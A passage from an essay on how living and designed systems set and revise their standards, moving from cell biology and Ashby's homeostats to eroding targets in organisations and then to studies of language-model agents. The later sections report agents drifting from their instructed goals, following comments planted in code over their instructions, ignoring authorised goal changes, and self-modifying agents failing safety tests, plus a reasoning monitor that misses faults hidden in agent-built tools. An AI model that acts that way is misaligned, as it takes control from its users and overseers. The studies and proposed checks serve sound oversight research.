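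A defender could build a bigger distribution that covers every phase of life, so that a caterpillar's model already includes the butterfly. Nave answers that no human lives long enough to do more than a tiny part of what humans can do, so a model covering all of it would be almost useless for predicting what a particular person will do next. New possibilities also often depend on events outside the organism. When Nave's great-grandmother turned one, nobody travelled several miles above the Atlantic, but by 1990 this was ordinary. Someone can list every state a pendulum could be in by studying the pendulum, but studying the great-grandmother would not have shown that aeroplanes would make such travel possible.

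Stability also doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones. Alaskan wood frogs can spend up to seven months frozen solid, and a frozen frog is extremely stable. The free energy principle gives no reason to think a frozen frog is doing worse than one that is eating.

Nave's alternative is constraint closure, which Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno developed. A constraint steers a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme steers a reaction. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and helps to maintain at least one other. Nave uses the example of a robot playing swingball to explain why mutual dependence between activities isn't enough. The robot hits a ball on a string, and the ball's return makes the robot swing again. If either activity stopped, the other would too, but the robot and the ball would remain intact, whereas a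 cell's enzymes and membrane would fall apart if the cell's activities stopped. The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* presents constraint closure as the approach Nave still finds promising after a 2025 book on the subject.

On this account, an organism remains the same organism because each of its stages produces the next. A state is good for the organism only if it fits the way the organism is producing itself at that time. Its essential variables can therefore change as it does, and revising them is a normal part of life.

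There are two reasons for caution. First, many of the examples look different at another level of description. If glucose intake is an essential variable, the bacterium has replaced it. If the essential variable is energy intake, the bacterium has changed only its *s*, which is what the second loop does. Nave doubts that any fixed description could be specific enough to pick out one organism and still cover all its changes. But a standard doesn't have to pick out one organism. "It keeps rebuilding itself" applies to every organism at every stage, so something general does seem to stay fixed. Second, a third loop has to respond to failure, but a gene arrives from another organism by accident. The growing tolerance to a poison is a better example, because exposure to the poison causes it.

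An organism may therefore be an exception to the dilemma about standards. Each change has to leave it able to keep producing itself, but everything else, including its diet and body plan, can drift, as the network of values did in the earlier example. This drift doesn't harm a bacterium, because nobody needs it to stay the same.

### Whether a cell can be wrong

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2013), in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, deny that cells have norms. They say a cell has dispositions, as sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water. To show how a norm differs from a disposition, they describe Manolo, a heavy smoker who lights a cigarette whenever he sees one. His doctor warns him about his lungs and he stops, though he still wants to smoke. The norm came from outside and restrained his disposition to smoke, and nobody can correct a bacterium in this way.

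They also draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add 2, who does well up to 1000, then writes 1004. He explains that he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" and so on. If his own reading settles what the rule is, he can never be wrong, and the word "rule" has no use. Only other people can enable him to distinguish being right from seeming right to himself. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that norms require a community. *Living systems* makes the related objection that the way organisms interact with their surroundings does not justify talk of purposes.

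Part of this dispute is about terminology. Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that a cell's behaviour is goal-directed and can succeed or fail, which is most of what Barandiaran and Egbert's definition requires. But they say that nobody can tell a failure caused by the cell's behaviour from one caused by a hostile environment. The metabolic model seems to answer this, because an observer can see whether a cell died after swimming away from food or after swimming towards it from a starting point that made survival impossible. However, the cell can't make this distinction itself, and a third loop would need to make it.

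### Whether Ashby's machines are passive

Franchi (2013), in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, read Ashby as holding that life is heteronomous, or governed from outside. A homeostat stays at rest until something disturbs it, and then moves only until it can rest again. If organisms worked like this, they could hardly be a source of standards.

Matthew Egbert, who worked on the metabolic model, replied in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013). He argued that living things must be active to keep their essential variables within limits. In the simulated cell, for example, *A* stays level only while the cell makes as much as it loses. He added that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptation, not autonomy, so Ashby's work neither supports nor contradicts the later theories. *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013)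 similarly argues that an animal can be active while its variables stay still. A person's temperature can stay at 37 degrees while she runs for a bus. According to *Interpreting Ashby*, Franchi's reading follows from the second edition of *Design for a Brain*, while the first edition is compatible with autonomy.

*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (Šekrst, 2026) goes further, arguing that Ashby's essential variables already are internal norms because the system reorganises when they cross a threshold inside it. But the homeostat's 45-degree limit was also inside the machine, and Ashby put it there. Šekrst deliberately leaves open where norms come from, so this argument can't show that a system supplies its own. Egbert's position seems the most reasonable. Ashby explained how a system can keep to its limits, and self-production is an attempt to explain why it has those particular limits.

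### What carries over to designed systems

Barandiaran and Egbert call the norms of artefacts derived, because whether a coffee machine is broken depends on what somebody wants from it. A machine that is useless in a café might be a perfectly good stage prop. Nave makes the same point with a harder case, the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the grid's voltage steady and itself runs on electricity, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But if the power failed, its wires and chips would still be there, and it could start again when the power came back.

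Firms and public services fall somewhere between a cell and a control centre. A hospital that stops paying wages soon loses its staff and much of what made it a hospital. A cell can break down a worn-out enzyme without wronging it, but a hospital's staff are people with aims of their own, and it can't treat them that way for the sake of its survival. The need to survive is also little help in deciding which patients to treat.

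The method of working out limits carries over better than the standard does. Suppose a charity spends £100,000 a month, receives £80,000, and has £60,000 in the bank. It is precarious because its money will run out in three months. If a new grant can arrive in two months, the charity can recover. If every funder takes at least four months to decide and the charity can't cut its costs, it is already in the terminal region, even though it has paid every bill so far. A fixed minimum balance of, say, £50,000 would have given no warning. The safe minimum depends on the monthly loss and on how quickly help can come, just as the cell's limit depends on its food.

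A designed system exists because people fund it, repair it or allow it to run, so it has to do what those people reward in order to survive. Making survival the standard therefore lets them choose the standard. A designer could try to avoid this by making the system more like an organism, with its own income and power supply and the ability to repair itself. The system would then come closer to having a standard of its own, but the people it was built to serve could no longer correct it by withdrawing their support.

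## Setting the pace of revision and detecting drift

People who fund or run a system can correct its targets only if they notice them slipping, and they can easily miss a target that moves a little at a time towards whatever the system has lately achieved. But a target that never moves may be impossible to meet for years. The speed of the third loop relative to the second has a large effect on both dangers.

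### A target that moves towards performance

Suppose a hospital laboratory aims to process 100 blood samples an hour and manages 60. Call the target *G* and the performance *P*, and let each move towards the other:

d*G*/d*t* = (*P* − *G*)/*a*

d*P*/d*t* = (*G* − *P*)/*b*

Here *a* and *b* are time constants, in days. A quantity with a time constant of 10 days covers about 63 per cent of the distance to a fixed value in the first 10 days, and about 63 per cent of what remains in the next 10. *P* rises because the second loop finds better ways of working, and *G* falls because the third loop relaxes the target.

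Multiplying the first equation by *a* and the second by *b*, then adding them, gives zero on the right-hand side. So *aG* + *bP* never changes, and the target and the performance must meet at

(100*a* + 60*b*)/(*a* + *b*).

If the target is slow (*a* = 30) and the performance fast (*b* = 10), they meet at 90. If the target is fast (*a* = 10) and the performance slow (*b* = 30), they meet at 70. The laboratory could have reached 100 in both cases.

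The gap between *G* and *P* shrinks with a time constant of *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is 7.5 days either way. A manager who charts only the gap will see the same curve whether it is closing because the laboratory is improving or because it is relaxing its target. To distinguish the two, the manager also needs to chart the target.

Now suppose the laboratory has only enough machines for 80 samples an hour, so *P* moves towards *G* or 80, whichever is lower.

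| Target | *a* | *b* | Final target | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | – | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Slow | 30 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Fast | 10 | 30 | 68.4 | 68.4 |

The locked target leaves a permanent gap of 20. The slow target falls to 80, the most the machines can do, and stops there. The fast target falls past 80 after about 7.7 days, when performance has reached only 64.5. From then on the machines' limit has no effect, and the target and performance meet at (10 × 80 + 30 × 64.5)/40, or about 68.4.

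In this example, the target never falls below 80 as long as *a* is at least twice *b*. A slightly lower ratio does little harm, since the target falls only to 79 when *a* = 15 and *b* = 10. Making the target far too slow does more harm. With *b* = 10, the target takes about 70 days to come within one sample of 80 when *a* = 30, and nearly 900 days when *a* = 300.

Slowing the target is also a rather poor remedy on its own when the laboratory could reach 100, because the target still settles 10 samples an hour below that. To reduce the gap to one, *a* would have to be 39 times *b*. Holding the target at 100 for 90 days before letting it move works better. Even the fast target then settles at 98.5 without the machine limit and at 79.8 with it. Performance has nearly finished rising by day 90, so the target ends up only slightly below what the laboratory can reach.

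The calculation assumes that staff keep trying for 90 days to hit a target that may be impossible. Real staff might not.

### Eroding goals in organisations

Researchers in system dynamics, the simulation of feedback in organisations and economies, call this problem eroding or drifting goals. In *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*, Kim describes people closing the gap between goal and performance by gradually lowering the goal, after which performance drifts down too. Meadows (1991) gave her own jogging as an example in a newspaper column. Her goal fell from six miles to four, then two, then none. She also criticised a proposal for national standards on when to close polluted beaches, because it would standardise the definition of pollution without cleaning anything up.

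Meadows's remedy was to "hold goals absolute" and set expectations by one's best performance. This prevents erosion, but it brings back the locked target, which can't be lowered even when the machines can't do more than 80.

A locked target can also make performance worse. Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, simulated a training programme that starts at a performance of 100 and could ideally reach 1,000. Managers state a goal, but staff work towards their own implicit goal, a mix of the stated goal and their past performance. If staff doubt they can reach the stated goal in time, they give it less weight and put in less effort.

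In one version, the programme lasts 200 days and staff also judge their progress over 12-day periods. With a stated goal of 600, performance stagnates and then the staff give up. With a goal of 450, performance recovers from an early setback, but the staff later give up. With a goal of 400, the staff reach the goal and stay there.

Barlas and Yasarcan then let the managers adjust the goal. It started at 900, fell early on, and rose again as performance improved. Performance reached about 500 in the same 200 days, so lowering the goal temporarily worked better than fixing it at 400. However, the managers' rule always kept the goal above current performance, by at least 45 points for most of the programme, and the ideal of 1,000 remained the upper limit.

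Slow adjustment sometimes did harm in their model. Erosion was more severe when the staff's picture of their own past performance changed slowly, because the memory of a poor start kept lowering the implicit goal. This suggests moving a target slowly but comparing it with recent results. The model is a simulation with assumed motivation curves, so its figures show how giving up could happen but not how common it is.

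According to The Systems Thinker's article, "the key challenge" is telling a legitimate adjustment from an eroding goal. In The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, a food company speeds up its production lines to save money. When sales of its fried potato snack start to fall, managers assume that people are eating less fried food. Because this explanation is plausible, nobody checks it for a long time. Customer research then finds that the snack tastes worse, and further analysis traces the decline back more than ten years.

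### Agents that revise their own value statements

An experiment from November 2026 comes close to testing a third loop in software. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 iterations of up to half an hour each. The program had to draw a polygon that enclosed as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. A separate scorer then ran it on 150 cases that the agents could not see.

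At the start of each iteration, the agent read a short value statement to guide what it changed next. "Openness" favoured bold rewrites, and "conservation" favoured small, well-tested steps. "Enhancement" was about beating the current record, and "transcendence" was about being useful to other people. The placebo was a statement in praise of birdsong and the smell of rain, and the control was a statement that the agent had no inherent values.

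In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before every iteration. In a follow-up, the agents could rewrite their statements and carry the changes forward. The safety rules stayed fixed throughout. They forbade agents from weakening a check to make it pass, and an agent that set itself a target could later add a harder one but not ease the old one. Each condition had ten runs.

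| Value statement | Mean score, fixed | Mean score, self-revised |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

Revision moved the best and worst conditions towards the middle. The range of the means shrank to about a third, from roughly 60,400 to 20,400, while their average hardly changed (about 548,300 before and 546,300 after). Only the fall for openness (*p* = 0.009) and the rise for conservation (*p* = 0.045) were statistically significant, and neither would quite meet the threshold after a strict correction for six comparisons.

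In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. This specificity may explain the convergence, since agents working on the same polygon problem probably learned similar lessons whatever their initial disposition. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the revised statements would help on another task.

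The experiment can't show whether the agents' values became ethically better or worse, because the score is only a count of fish. An agent could have deleted every word about other people from its "transcendence" statement, and the score would have changed only if the deletion changed the polygons. Liang and colleagues warn that a higher score doesn't make a value statement ethically preferable or an agent safe or fair.

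It also tests a third loop only in part. The agents could not change the score, so their value statements worked more like parameters than essential variables. The rule that targets may only get harder applies more directly. It completely prevents targets from eroding, but an agent that set itself an impossible target could not relax it.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

An agent's working goal can also change without anybody deciding to revise it. Researchers call this goal drift, and the main difficulty in measuring it is separating it from incompetence. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, separated the two by running each agent twice in a simulated investment fund, once undisturbed and once with messages that argued for a different goal. If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure, its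 drift score was 0.2. They also counted inaction as drift, such as failing to sell shares that served an earlier goal. All four models they tested, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (March 2026) moved the test to programming in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They used three fairly small models: GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. They used an instruction file to tell the agent to favour one value over another, such as speed over security, and in half of the experiments they used comments in the code to argue for the opposite. Each experiment had ten runs of 12 requests.

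The models drifted mostly towards security and privacy. When the instructions told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed and the comments argued against this, it was disobeying in every run by the ninth step. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it mostly obeyed. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it.

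A programmer might welcome an agent that refuses to skip a security check, but the same tendency lets anyone who can add a comment to the code change the agent's behavior by inventing a security problem. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge the study's clear limits. The codebases were small, the constraints forced somewhat artificial either-or choices, and all three pairs of values involved safety.

Drift can pass from one agent to another through the record of earlier work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test and found that newer models almost entirely resisted the pressure. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings.

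Menon and colleagues also found the opposite fault. When they changed the official goal partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A system with a third loop would need to ignore pressure from its surroundings but still accept authorised revisions.

Newer agents keep to their goals well when nobody pressures them to deviate. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build computer games in runs that lasted hours and took around a thousand model calls. The agents stayed on the user's task 96 to 100 per cent of the time. One model's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100 to 91.4 per cent towards the end of large tasks, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal. This work had typically been approved after the agent wrote the plan. A monitor that compared the agent's work with its initial plan would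 have wrongly flagged it as drift.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools are a greater concern. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with identical ones that could not change themselves. The self-revising agents completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks and the others 35.7 per cent, but 43.9 per cent of the self-revising agents' tests ended in a safety failure, compared with none for the others. For example, one agent built a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

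The gap between 43.9 per cent and zero exaggerates the typical risk, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the frozen agent was safe and the revised one failed. Across all the candidate tasks, the revised agent failed on about 32 per cent and the frozen one on about 24 per cent. This difference also comes from a search for failures, but it is large enough to take seriously. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied a different setting, in which models train on data they have generated themselves, and found that safety declined gradually during training.

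*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports more alarming numbers, including a 42 per cent fall in task success across 847 workflows and drift after a median of 73 interactions. It also reports an 81.5 per cent reduction from three remedies combined. But the study simulated its agents and did not measure real ones, so all its figures depend on the settings of the simulation and shouldn't count as evidence of how often agents drift. Its finding that drifting systems need about three times as much human intervention is also partly circular, because human intervention is one of the twelve components of its drift index.

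There is still no standard test for goal drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds several proposed measures, all at an early stage. A single drift score can also hide the cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that still has the goal but has lost track of which object it concerns. Reminding the agent of its goal might fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help an agent that is working on the wrong file.

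### Checks on a revision

The laboratory example suggests holding a target for about three times the time constant of performance before relaxing it. A designer can estimate that time constant from how long earlier improvements took to work. A fixed delay is dangerous when waiting is expensive, as it was for the Bank of England in 1992. In such cases, an emergency relaxation that expires on a set date is safer than a permanent one. Monitoring should be quick even where revision is slow, because a mistaken revision gets harder to undo the longer it lasts.

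Somebody outside the system should approve the larger changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes that an agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself only if the subgoal stays within the agent's existing mission, adds no permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. Changes to the mission or the privacy policy would need the owner's approval. This division seems sensible, although it is a proposed design rather than an empirical finding.

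The approver should compare each proposal with the original target as well as the current one. Five successive cuts of 5 per cent take a target from 100 to about 77, though each looks minor, and people's preferences may adapt along the way. The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* criticizes most tests of agents for accepting the agent's own report that it has finished.

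A record of reasons is most useful if people write it before the results come in. The laboratory might record that 100 samples an hour is out of reach because the machines can handle only 80, and that adding two machines would justify restoring the target. Later reviewers can then check both statements. A software agent's stated reasons may not reveal the fault. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read an agent's reasoning and stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs, while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worse when the fault was inside a tool the agent had made, because the reasoning could look harmless until the tool ran.

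During a trial period, the system should keep measuring the old variable. Suppose the laboratory replaces samples per hour with the share of results that reach a doctor within an hour. If samples per hour fall while more results arrive on time, the new variable may be directing effort to the right place, or the laboratory may be neglecting the difficult samples. A third measure that neither variable includes, such as how often doctors have to repeat a test, can help show which is happening. Britain likewise kept monitoring money growth after it adopted its inflation target. Software can be compared with a frozen copy that does the same tasks, as in the experiments of Das and colleagues.

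Finally, the system needs a way to undo a revision, and restoring the old target may not be enough. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself to favour quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the original. The agent's decisiveness score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change, but fell only to 5.4 after the restoration. About two thirds of the change remained because the agent still had the memories.

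That test used five tasks, one family of models and another language model as the judge. In a follow-up with two families of models, the answers again did not return to their starting point, but Tallam could not rule out that any extra text in the agent's memory would have had the same effect. Still, a designer would be wise to save the memory and tools along with the old target. An organisation can do the equivalent by keeping the staff and equipment that the old target needs until the trial is over.

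### Signs that a revision only excuses failure

Several signs should make a reviewer suspicious:

- The target has moved more than the performance, and nobody has shown that the old target was out of reach.
- The new target is at or just below the latest result.
- The proposal follows a missed target, although there are obvious settings that nobody has tried.
- Every revision so far has made the target easier.
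- People promise to restore the old target when things settle down, but give no date.
- The system stops measuring the old variable on the day it adopts the new one.
- The explanation blames something outside the system, such as customers' changing tastes, and nobody has checked it.
- The people who missed the target chose its replacement.

A justified revision can show some of these signs too. Britain dropped its £M3 target after repeatedly missing it, but the relationship between £M3 and national income had changed.

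When the signs are mixed, a reviewer can restore the old target for a limited time and watch performance. Suppose the laboratory has settled at 68 samples an hour under the fast target. If it aims for 100 again and performance climbs to 79 over the next 90 days, the relaxed target was too low. If performance then stays just under 80 while the staff keep trying, 100 was too high.
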